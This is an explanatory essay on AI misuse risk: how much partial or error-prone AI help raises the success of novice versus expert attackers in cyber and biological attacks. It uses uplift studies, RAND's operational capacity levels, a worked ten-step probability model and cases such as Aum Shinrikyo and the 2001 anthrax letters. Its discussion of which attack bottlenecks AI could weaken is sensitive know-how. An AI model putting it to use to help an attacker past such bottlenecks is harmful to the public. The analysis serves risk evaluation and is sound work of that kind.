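# How attacker skill changes the value of incomplete AI assistance

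## What is incomplete AI assistance, and why does it matter who receives it?

Incomplete AI assistance is help from an AI system that covers only part of what a task needs or contains errors. Its value depends heavily on who receives it. Suppose a mechanic and a complete beginner each get the same manual for changing a car's timing belt, and the manual skips one step and gives the wrong tightness for a bolt. The mechanic notices the error, fills in the missing step from experience and finishes a little sooner than usual. The beginner may get stuck at the missing step, or follow the wrong figure and damage the engine. But the mechanic would have finished the job without the manual, and the beginner would not have tried, so it is not obvious which of them gained more from it.

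The same uncertainty comes up when the task is harmful. Researchers who test AI systems for possible misuse often find that a system can help with some parts of a cyberattack or dangerous laboratory procedure but not others. To judge how much danger this partial help adds, they need a threat model, which is a description of who might cause which harm, by which steps and with what help. The actor profile is the part of the threat model that describes the attackers' assumed skill, resources, numbers and aims. AI companies include such profiles in their safety frameworks.

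### Chains, gaps and uplift

An attack chain is the ordered set of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal, and end-to-end completion means finishing every step. Chains vary widely in length: the two test attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* have 32 steps (against a corporate network) and 7 (against an industrial control system). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks that assume the attacker must succeed at every step. The paper describes this assumption as a first approximation because it leaves out partial success, such as an intruder copying only some of the files, which can still do some damage.

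A partial output is AI help that covers only part of what a harmful task needs, or covers it with errors. The remaining gap is whatever the user must still supply, such as further steps, corrections, equipment or money. The same text can leave two people with very different remaining gaps. Often there is also a bottleneck, a step at which a given person usually fails, and help with other steps then changes little. In biology, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the skill needed to carry out complex protocols as one of the main barriers for novices. A written plan may do little to lower that barrier.

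Uplift is how much better a user does with the AI than the same user would do with other available tools, such as web search. Those tools are the baseline because a search engine already helps an attacker a good deal. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study test people with their ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. In a study using eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet.

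The benefit of assistance can be expressed as absolute uplift, which is the rise in the probability of success in percentage points, or as relative uplift, which is the new probability divided by the old one. In a hypothetical example, a user who goes from 1% to 4% has an absolute uplift of 3 points and a relative uplift of 4, while a user who goes from 60% to 80% has an absolute uplift of 20 points and a relative uplift of about 1.33. Reporting only one measure can make either user appear to benefit more, depending on the measure.

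Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which becomes infinite when the user could not have done the task without the AI. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense when someone becomes fully able to do the task. The sign is cruder when the ratio compares probabilities of success, because a person whose chance rises from zero to 1 in 10,000 also has an infinite ratio.

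### Four ways for help to fall short

The simplest defect is a missing step. When the AI refuses a request, the user can see that something is missing. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for UK AISI, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Half of the participants with AI access met a refusal at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. But a plan that omits a step without warning looks finished, so the user has to know the task well enough to notice the omission before looking for the missing step elsewhere.

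A wrong step is harder on the user, who must doubt it, find the error and then correct it. The mistake may surface only several steps later, after it has used up time and materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such errors in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 participants, where the AI models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than participants with only the internet, but the two groups asked for the right materials at similar rates.

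Advice can also be correct but too general to act on, so the user has to work out how it applies to a particular network or piece of equipment. In the same trial, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with molecular cloning (joining selected pieces of DNA), where they needed recommendations specific to their own case. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of getting accurate, task-specific answers from the models. With this kind of output, skill may therefore matter both in asking the question and in applying the answer.

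The last kind of incompleteness comes from AI agents, which carry out actions themselves, such as running commands on a computer, whereas a chatbot only gives advice. An agent's run can stop midway because it has used up its computing budget, a process hangs, or the agent keeps repeating something that does not work. What the user must then contribute varies enormously, and in some cases it is only some money and patience. UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave their agents little guidance and stepped in only to work around hung processes.

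If the agent is truly stuck, though, the user must work out what it has done, check which of its claims are true and carry out the next step by hand. In a benchmark by the training company Hack The Box, reported by the trade news site SecurityBrief, lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it and often fell into unproductive loops. The company attributed this to limited oversight and limited fluency with the tools. Hack The Box sells training in those skills, so its explanation needs independent support.

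### Why evaluators give partial credit, and what half marks leave out

If an attack chain is scored pass or fail, the score stays near zero until very late. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 participants with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core sequence of tasks. In the RAND hacking trial, almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. When so few people finish, a pass-fail score cannot distinguish a useless tool from one that helps users complete most of the chain. It also gives little warning, because successive models could each get further along a chain and still score zero until one of them finished it.

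Evaluators therefore use partial credit, which counts the steps completed. Hong and colleagues divided their laboratory tasks into 22 monitored steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of these steps, a pattern that the pass-fail result did not show. They suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but the trial ended after eight weeks and did not test it.

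If an agent completes 16 steps of a 32-step attack, that score alone doesn't show how much risk the agent poses. Steps are not equally hard. Most attackers may be able to do the 16 that the agent finished with ordinary tools, in which case the AI has done little more than save them time, and the seventeenth may be the bottleneck. A test may also lack obstacles that a real attack would meet. Sperisen and colleagues point out that typical hacking tests have no active defenders who could detect the intruder and respond. The score also leaves out the user's skill. Half the chain may be all the help needed by someone who can do the other 16 steps unaided, but the attack still fails if the user can do none of them.

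### How skilled is the attacker?

Attackers fall roughly into three skill levels. A novice has no training or practice in the field of the attack. An intermediate actor has general technical or scientific training but no specialist experience with the attack. An expert has worked professionally in the field.

A finer scale for cyberattacks has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo et al., RAND, 2024), a report on the theft of AI models, sets out the scale, and other researchers now use it for cyber threats in general. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions, which are summarized below.

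| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
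| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far fewer resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in a range of professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
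| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND presents the levels as thresholds on a continuum, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. The titles are only examples of who might belong at each level, and the definition applies when it conflicts with the title.

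The OC levels reflect resources and access as well as skill. Between OC1 and OC5 the number of people grows a thousandfold and the budget a millionfold, so an attacker can move up by hiring as well as by learning. An employee with legitimate access and modest hacking ability is at OC3, the same level as criminal groups of ten professionals. The levels also classify operations rather than attackers, and one intelligence agency may run operations at several levels. Murray and colleagues therefore define an OC3 actor as one who would mount OC3 operations at most. The benchmark for OC1 is a person with some professional expertise, but the level also covers anything less capable. Complete beginners therefore have no level of their own, which is a real limitation for a question about novices.

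Studies also define "novice" and "expert" differently. The novices in the laboratory trial had little laboratory experience, but 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Many would count as intermediate on the three-grade scale above. The RAND hacking trial divided participants into novices and a "technical" group, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Hack The Box sorted teams by ranking, which measures performance rather than training. An uplift figure for novices in one study can therefore describe people quite unlike the novices in another, so any comparison of these figures has to start with who took part in each study.

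### One output, different remaining gaps

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno in August 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a gate and a ladder to show how these pieces fit together. The gate is the point beyond which a specified actor can feasibly cause a specified harmful outcome, and its height represents difficulty, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder's rungs are the resources the actor can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, materials, staff, infrastructure and access. Almost every actor already has some rungs, but a criminal group, a laboratory and a state each start with different ones. The AI adds more, and the rungs still missing are the remaining gap.

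In one of the essay's examples, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable phages. Someone given only the list of candidates would still have to filter, synthesise and screen them. Staff at a well-resourced laboratory already do this kind of work, but a novice lacks the means and training for it. CSIS concludes that such research does little to show that a malicious novice will soon make bioweapons, but that it may well strengthen a capable laboratory or insider.

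An impressive AI skill is not by itself a dangerous capability. CSIS wants evaluations to state the harmful outcome, who the actor is and what they already have, and which bottleneck the AI weakens. It also wants them to state how this changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, what human work and physical constraints remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. A count of completed steps gives almost none of this information.

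The ladder is an analogy and isn't based on measurements. It works well for missing steps, which are like absent rungs, but has no obvious place for wrong ones. A wrong step is more like a rung that breaks when someone stands on it, and whether the climber can tell beforehand again depends on skill.

One can partly calculate whether experts or novices gain more from a given partial output, using each user's chance of success at every step. People who disagree about it usually hold one of two views. Some think partial output mostly helps experts, because they can catch its errors, supply what is missing and finish the attack, while a novice gets stuck at the first step it does not cover. Others think it mostly helps novices, because it makes starting easier for many people who would otherwise never have tried. Experts could already do most of what it covers, so they gain little except time.

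## How does the arithmetic of a multi-step attack favour one group or the other?

Suppose an attack has ten steps, and all ten must succeed. A novice succeeds at any one step with probability 0.3 and an expert with probability 0.9. An AI system covers some of the steps, and on those steps either user succeeds with probability 0.95. These numbers are invented and real attacks are less tidy, but a simple model makes it easy to see how each assumption affects the result.

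The chance of finishing the attack is the product of the chances at each of its ten steps. If the AI covers k steps, with a 95% chance of success on each, and the user's own chance on each of the others is s, the chance of finishing is 0.95ᵏ × s¹⁰⁻ᵏ. Without AI, the novice's chance is 0.3¹⁰, about 6 in a million, and the expert's is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The expert is three times as likely to succeed at each step but 59,049 times (3¹⁰) as likely to finish.

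| Steps the AI covers | Novice's chance | Expert's chance | Novice's absolute uplift (points) | Expert's absolute uplift (points) | Novice's relative uplift | Expert's relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000006 | 0.349 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.000019 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.433 | 0.06 | 8.4 | 101 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.457 | 0.19 | 10.8 | 318 | 1.31 |
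| 7 | 0.019 | 0.509 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 3,200 | 1.46 |
| 9 | 0.189 | 0.567 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 32,000 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 59.9 | 25.0 | 101,000 | 1.72 |

The expert has the larger absolute uplift until the AI covers the last step. With nine of the ten steps covered, the expert's chance of success has risen by 21.9 percentage points and the novice's by 18.9. Covering the tenth step raises the novice's chance from 19% to 60%, because the attack no longer depends on the novice's own 0.3 chance of completing a step.

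Relative uplift is greater for the novice however many steps the AI covers. Each covered step multiplies the novice's chance of success by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2, and the expert's by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. With four steps covered, the novice is about 100 times as likely to succeed as without the AI, but still fails more than 99.9% of the time.

Under partial credit, an AI that covers five of the ten steps gets half marks. With its help, the novice has 0.3% of the chance of success they would have with full coverage, while the expert has 76% of theirs.

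### Why help is worth more to someone who can do the rest

The idea of multiplying steps in this way comes from economics. Kremer (1993) used it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* to explain large differences in wages and output. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer considers a production process with n tasks and defines a worker's skill, q, as the expected share of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Multiplying all the q's together, along with terms for capital and the number of tasks, gives the expected output.

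The gain from improving one task therefore depends on how well people do all the others. When the AI covers a single step in the ten-step attack, the expert's chance on that step rises by 0.05 and the novice's by 0.65. The expert gets through the other nine steps with probability 0.387, so the help adds 0.05 × 0.387, or about 0.019, to the expert's chance of finishing. The novice gets through the other nine with probability 0.00002, so the same help adds only about 0.000013. The expert's chance of finishing rises about 1,500 times as much as the novice's, even though the novice's improvement on the step is 13 times as large.

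This is why, in Kremer's model of the labour market, firms with skilled workers on the first n − 1 tasks bid the most for a skilled worker on the last. By the same reasoning, an expert attacker should be willing to pay more than a novice for the same partial output if a successful attack is worth the same to both.

Other economists have since applied the idea to automation. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's argument that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that adding up the risk task by task gives a misleading measure of a job's exposure to AI, because the risk depends on where the bottlenecks are.

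Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, add the condition that people use a technology for a task only if it does the task better than they can. In their simplest case, a job has two tasks, one worker is better than the other at both, and a technology can take over one of the tasks. As the technology improves, the weaker worker adopts it first and catches up a little. Once it passes the stronger worker's skill, both use it, and further improvements widen the gap because the stronger worker is better at the task that remains.

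The ten-step model starts at this later stage, since the AI's chance of success on each step it covers is 0.95 and the expert's is 0.9. If the AI's chance were only 0.8, the expert would do better to ignore it and would gain nothing, except perhaps some time. A novice with seven steps covered would still see their chance of completing the attack rise from 6 in a million to about 0.6%. The expert therefore gains more than the novice in absolute terms only if the AI is better than the expert at some of the steps.

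Benzell and Myers list ten studies of generative AI in ordinary work, such as customer support, coding and legal work. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven of them and widened it in three. Their model could explain these mixed results. In it, the effect on the gap depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker and on whether workers who are good at one task are also good at the others. The model assumes that people use AI sensibly, but Benzell and Myers admit that this is not always true, since people in some experiments did worse with AI than without it.

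### Counting attackers and harm

Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single chain of tasks, so a firm can't substitute two mediocre chefs for one good one. Likewise, a thousand novices working on the same attack would not match an expert. But if each novice runs a separate attack, every success adds to the group's total.

Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts each make one attempt. The table below gives the expected number of extra successes with AI. Its last column shows how many times as harmful as a novice's success an expert's would have to be for both groups to add the same total harm.

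| Steps the AI covers | Extra successes by novices | Extra successes by experts | Harm ratio at which the groups tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 1.08 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.95 | 1.34 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 18.8 | 1.60 | 12 |
| 9 | 189 | 2.19 | 87 |
| 10 | 599 | 2.50 | 239 |

When the AI covers four steps, it adds more successful attacks among experts than among novices. When it covers five, it adds more among novices, but experts still carry out more attacks in total because they also succeed without AI. The expected totals at five steps are 4.6 successful attacks by experts and 1.9 by novices. At six steps, novices are expected to carry out 5.9 and experts 4.8. An evaluator measuring what the AI adds can therefore reach a different answer from an investigator trying to work out who probably carried out a given attack.

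Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found a similar crossover in a model of biological risk. Their attacker must complete N independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The expected perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, even though there are many more weak ones. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. AI that covers a step almost perfectly has nearly the same effect as removing it.

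The ten-step model holds the number of attackers fixed. If AI also led another 1,000 novices to try, the novices would add 1.18 successes at four steps, more than the experts' 0.84, even if the AI did not improve further.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, uses more realistic inputs to estimate the risk that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people of each type by their chance of technical success, their chance of avoiding capture, their likelihood of trying, the chance that an epidemic takes off and the deaths that would follow. It then considers a hypothetical future AI that can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack.

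In this scenario, the share of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could make a virus rises from about 20% to 40%. Among people with only a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, it rises from about 1% to 11%. The increase is larger in percentage points for the doctorate holders (20 against 10), but larger in relative terms for the bachelor's graduates (11-fold against twofold). Righetti counts about 150,000 people in the first group and 20 million in the second, so the increases amount to about 30,000 more capable people with doctorates and 2 million more with bachelor's degrees.

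Righetti assumes that, before AI, a person with a biology doctorate is about ten times as likely as a science graduate to make an attempt in a given year. This difference in intent narrows the ratio of nearly 70 to 1 but is far too small to cancel it, and the scenario also doubles the graduates' likelihood of trying. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year. This result depends on a 10-point rise among graduates, an assumed threshold that no trial has measured. The other inputs rest heavily on judgement, although six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave similar median estimates.

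Righetti uses the same death toll for every type of attacker. That may be reasonable for an epidemic, which spreads by itself once started, but it would be a poor assumption for hacking, where a skilled intruder may be able to choose a more valuable target and do more damage once inside. Suppose an expert's success in the ten-step attack does five times as much harm as a novice's. When the AI covers five steps, the experts now add 5.4 units of harm and the novices add 1.9, which reverses the order again. The experts still lead at six steps, but at seven the novices lead by 18.8 to 8.0. If an expert's success does 100 times as much harm, the experts stay ahead until the AI covers the last step.

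Murray and colleagues' cyber models combine the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more.

### When some of the AI's steps are wrong

Now suppose the AI covers all ten steps of the attack, but gets each one right only with probability 0.9. When a step is wrong, an expert notices and repairs it with probability 0.8, and a novice with probability 0.1. Each step then works with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 for the expert and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 for the novice. The chance that all ten steps work is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, for the expert and 0.91¹⁰, or 39%, for the novice, so a gap of seven points per step becomes a gap of 43 points over the whole attack.

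The expert gains 47 points over working alone and the novice 39, so the expert has the larger absolute uplift even though the AI covers every step. The AI's success rate of 0.9 per step is the same as the expert's, so someone who followed its output without repairing anything would finish 35% of the time, as the expert does alone. An expert who trusted the AI completely would therefore gain nothing, and all 47 points come from catching its mistakes. The novice gets 35 points from the AI's correct steps and only 4 from repairs.

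Lower accuracy hurts the novice much more. If the AI is right on 70% of steps, the expert still finishes 54% of attempts, but the novice only 4%. At 50%, the expert's success rate falls to 35%, the same as without AI, and the novice's to about 0.25%. Higher accuracy helps the novice more, and above about 93% the novice has the larger absolute uplift. Even when each expert gains more than each novice, the novices can again add more successes in total because there are more of them. At 90% accuracy, the 1,000 novices add 389 successes and the 10 experts fewer than 5.

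This calculation probably overstates novices' chances, because it assumes that users never "correct" a step that was already right. If a novice spoils one correct step in ten, the chance of getting each step right falls to 0.82 and the chance of finishing falls to about 14%.

### Changing the assumptions

Independence between steps is hard to defend, because a person who gets through five steps has probably shown some aptitude for the sixth. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 novices succeed at each step with probability 0.25 and the other 100 with probability 0.75. The average is still 0.3, but without AI the group now achieves 5.6 successes instead of 0.006, nearly all of them by the more able 100. AI that covers five steps adds 13.4 successes instead of 1.87, while the group's relative uplift falls from 318 to 3.4. A mixed group of novices is therefore more dangerous than its average suggests,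 and the large ratios in the first table come mostly from treating all novices as identical.

There is some evidence on how failures accumulate over a long task, though it comes from AI agents and people doing ordinary technical work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, suggested that an agent has a roughly constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is equivalent to the ten-step model with a great many small steps. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

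Ord later changed his mind. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), newer analyses fitted the curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S is the chance of still being on course at time t, s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The risk of failure is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. If a novice passed the first step of the attack with probability 0.3 and the risk then fell as steeply as the human estimate implies, the chance of finishing all ten steps unaided would be about 6%, compared with about 6 in a million if the risk stayed constant.

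That correction is large, and it relies on a curve taken from tasks that may have little in common with an attack. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the curve has two possible explanations. Failure may become less likely as a task proceeds, or the data may mix easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations, which a single set of results across many tasks cannot do. Under either explanation, raising one average to the tenth power makes novices look less capable than they are and exaggerates their relative uplift.

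Steps also differ in difficulty, so the novices' gain depends heavily on which ones the AI covers. A novice might have a 0.5 chance of success on each of five easier steps and a 0.1 chance on each of five harder ones, again averaging 0.3. If the AI covers the easier five, 1,000 novices gain fewer than 0.01 successes in total. If it covers the harder five, they gain 24. The experts, who have a 0.9 chance on every step, gain 1.08 in both cases. A test that counted the steps covered would give both AI systems the same score of 50%.

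Experts can have weak points too. A skilled intruder might know little about turning stolen data into money. If an expert has a 0.9 chance of success on each of nine steps and 0.1 on the tenth, their chance of finishing alone is 4%. An AI that covers the tenth step raises it to 37%, a larger gain than the expert in the first table gets from full coverage. Uneven skills therefore move the result towards experts when the AI covers their weak steps.

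The effect of retries depends on what counts as harm. If each attacker makes ten attempts and every success does damage, all the totals rise tenfold and their order stays the same. If only an attacker's first success counts, experts gain very little from AI, because 98.6% of them would succeed at least once without it. AI that covers five steps would then add about 0.1 successful attackers among the 10 experts and 18.6 among the 1,000 novices. Novices benefit even more if they can repeat a failed step without restarting the attack. Three tries at each step would raise an unaided novice's chance of finishing from 6 in a million to 1.5%.

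However, a failed attempt can alert the target or use up materials, and how much is lost depends on where in the chain the attempt fails. In one version of Kremer's model, workers do the tasks in order and can stop as soon as they notice a mistake. Firms then put their most skilled workers on the last stages, where an error destroys the most previous work. In the ten-step attack, the chance of success is the same whether the AI covers the first five steps or the last five. But a novice who gets help with the first five will usually fail later, after spending more time and money, and may not have enough left to try again.

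The model also assumes that the user's own skill stays the same. A person who learns from the AI's explanations might improve on the steps it doesn't cover, and someone who has less to do can spend longer on what remains. Gans and Goldfarb include the second effect in their model, where workers spend the time that automation saves on the tasks they still do by hand. If either effect raised a novice's chance of success on each of the five uncovered steps from 0.3 to 0.4, the novice's chance of finishing would rise from 0.19% to 0.79%. For an expert, an increase from 0.9 to 0.92 on each of those steps would raise the chance of finishing from 46% to 51%. The individual expert still gains more percentage points, but the extra successes rise from 1.87 to 7.9 among the 1,000 novices and only from 1.08 to 1.6 among the 10 experts. Learning therefore favours the novices as a group, provided they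 learn rather than just copy.

A single bottleneck that only experts can pass has the opposite effect, and it can outweigh everything else in the model. If a novice's chance of passing one step is 0.001 and the AI covers the other nine, a thousand novices add 0.63 successes and 10 experts add 2.19. Without the bottleneck, the novices would have added 189. If the novice's chance on that step is zero, no number of novices will succeed. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do.

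Whether such a step exists depends on the attack. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one exists for new biological agents that spread by themselves. He says one stage of development is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the stages before it, and that neither AI nor advances in biotechnology make it easier. He concludes that only highly resourced malicious actors could succeed. His argument is theoretical and meant to substitute for missing data, so the size of the barrier is uncertain. The barrier also depends more on resources than skill, so a lone expert would fail at the same step as a novice.

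## Why might partial outputs help experts most?

In *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses. That Might Be the Wrong Question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sophie Kim (2026) argues that experts matter more than novices and benefit from AI sooner. She was responding to a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research organisation Active Site, in which AI did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks. Kim calls the trial a landmark but thinks it studied the wrong people. She worries more about people who know part of the field but lack a particular piece of knowledge, some equipment or practice in one procedure.

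The argument that partial outputs help experts most has five premises. Experts know what to ask an AI, notice when its answers are wrong, and can supply the steps it leaves out. They are often stuck on a single problem, so partial help can be enough. Their attacks also do more damage when they succeed.

### What an expert adds to an incomplete answer

Asking a good question takes knowledge. Someone whose experiment has failed is likely to get a more useful answer if they describe which parts worked and which explanations they have ruled out than if they only ask why it failed. The novices' trouble with molecular cloning in the trial is loosely consistent with this.

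An expert who can put a precise question to an AI can also ask a colleague or search the literature. For an ordinary researcher, this is a strong reason to expect little uplift, because uplift counts only what the AI adds to other sources of help. An attacker, however, risks giving the plan away by asking a colleague. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within covert weapons programmes. An AI can replace the colleague whom the attacker dares not ask, although a company that monitors its users may notice the questions. It doesn't have the same advantage over the literature, which anyone can read in private.

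Experts are also better at catching errors. In the earlier calculation with a 90% accurate AI, the expert's entire gain came from repairing them. By contrast, Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes someone in an improvised laboratory who might take weeks to understand why their cultures had failed, or might never find out. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

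Checking an AI's answer can take more time than the answer saves, though. Suppose an expert needs T hours to do a step alone, spends c hours getting and checking the AI's answer, and does the step by hand if the answer is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T, so the AI saves time only if c is less than pT. For a ten-hour step and an AI that is right 70% of the time, the expected total is five hours if getting and checking the answer takes two hours. If it takes eight, the expected total is eleven hours, which is longer than doing the step alone. This premise is therefore most convincing when an expert can spot an error by reading the answer, and less so when the only reliable check is to run the whole experiment.

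Even if experts can fill in missing steps, as the third premise holds, they can still have much to gain from AI, because few people can reliably complete the hardest attacks alone. Righetti estimated that only about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a virus without AI. Someone with a 99% chance of success at each of ten steps has less to gain, because they already finish about 90% of the time and AI can add at most ten percentage points to their chance of finishing. But AI may still help an expert who would have succeeded anyway to finish sooner or attack more targets.

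However, expertise in a neighbouring field may not be enough to fill the gaps. George Mason University (2024), summarising Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research, says that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents does not easily translate into the ability to make weapons. It adds that new technologies, including AI, do not remove this barrier, because people need new expertise to solve the problems these technologies create.

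AI can now supply some of that new expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports growing evidence that general language models can operate specialised biological AI models, which researchers use for work such as designing proteins. A biologist who could not use such software before may therefore face one less obstacle. GovAI expects non-experts to benefit too, but someone still has to make and test the designs, and the biologist is better placed to do that.

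The third and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. An expert who is good at every step has no bottleneck for the AI to remove, and one who is weak at many steps cannot fill the gaps the AI leaves. Partial help is most useful to someone who is good at every step except the one it covers, like the expert in the earlier example whose chance of finishing rose from 4% to 37%. It is unclear how many would-be attackers fit that description.

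### Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and many gaps

Kim's first historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. She notes that some of its members had graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal, the cult recruited talented people and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations.

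Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes repeated attempts in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, none of which appears to have harmed anyone. The head of the programme had pursued doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical knowledge of working with bacteria, which both weapons required.

Much of what is known about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

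The cult did better with chemical weapons, killing 20 people in two sarin attacks. Danzig attributed this to the fact that an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry. The necessary equipment and materials were also easy to buy. If he is right, the value of a written partial output to a trained person depends on how much of the necessary knowledge can be written down.

Bleek's account suggests that the biological programme's experts faced several bottlenecks, not only their inexperience with bacteria. He calls the failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several problems would have been enough to cause it. The cult probably never obtained harmful strains. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow them, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the material, and its crude methods of spreading it would have sickened few other people.

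Suppose, for illustration, that the cult had a 1 in 10 chance of getting past each of those four problems. Its overall chance would have been 1 in 10,000, and help that removed one problem would have raised it only to 1 in 1,000.

The case also complicates the premise about noticing errors. Mice given the cult's botulinum product showed no toxic effects, but members still sprayed large amounts of the liquid from trucks. CNAS adds that leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. An AI that pointed out mistakes probably would not have helped a group that ignored its own test results.

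In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) takes the failure as a sign that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people claim. Bleek is more cautious about generalising from such an odd group. He attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the task's inherent difficulty, and warns that a future group might be more competent.

The Aum case supports Kim's claim that people with scientific training sometimes attempt mass murder, but it offers much less support for the idea that a fragment of help would have been enough. On the skill scale used here, a virologist working with bacteria for the first time is closer to an intermediate actor than to an expert, as are most of the people Kim is worried about.

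### The anthrax letters, and how many experts want to do harm

Kim's second example is the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media organisations in 2001. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease research institute, acted alone. Investigators traced the spores to a batch he had created and maintained, and cited his considerable skill with the necessary equipment.

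Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an independent committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account but could not rule out other sources on scientific grounds. The committee took no position on anyone's guilt. Kim is suitably careful in writing that a senior biodefence researcher "likely" carried out the attacks.

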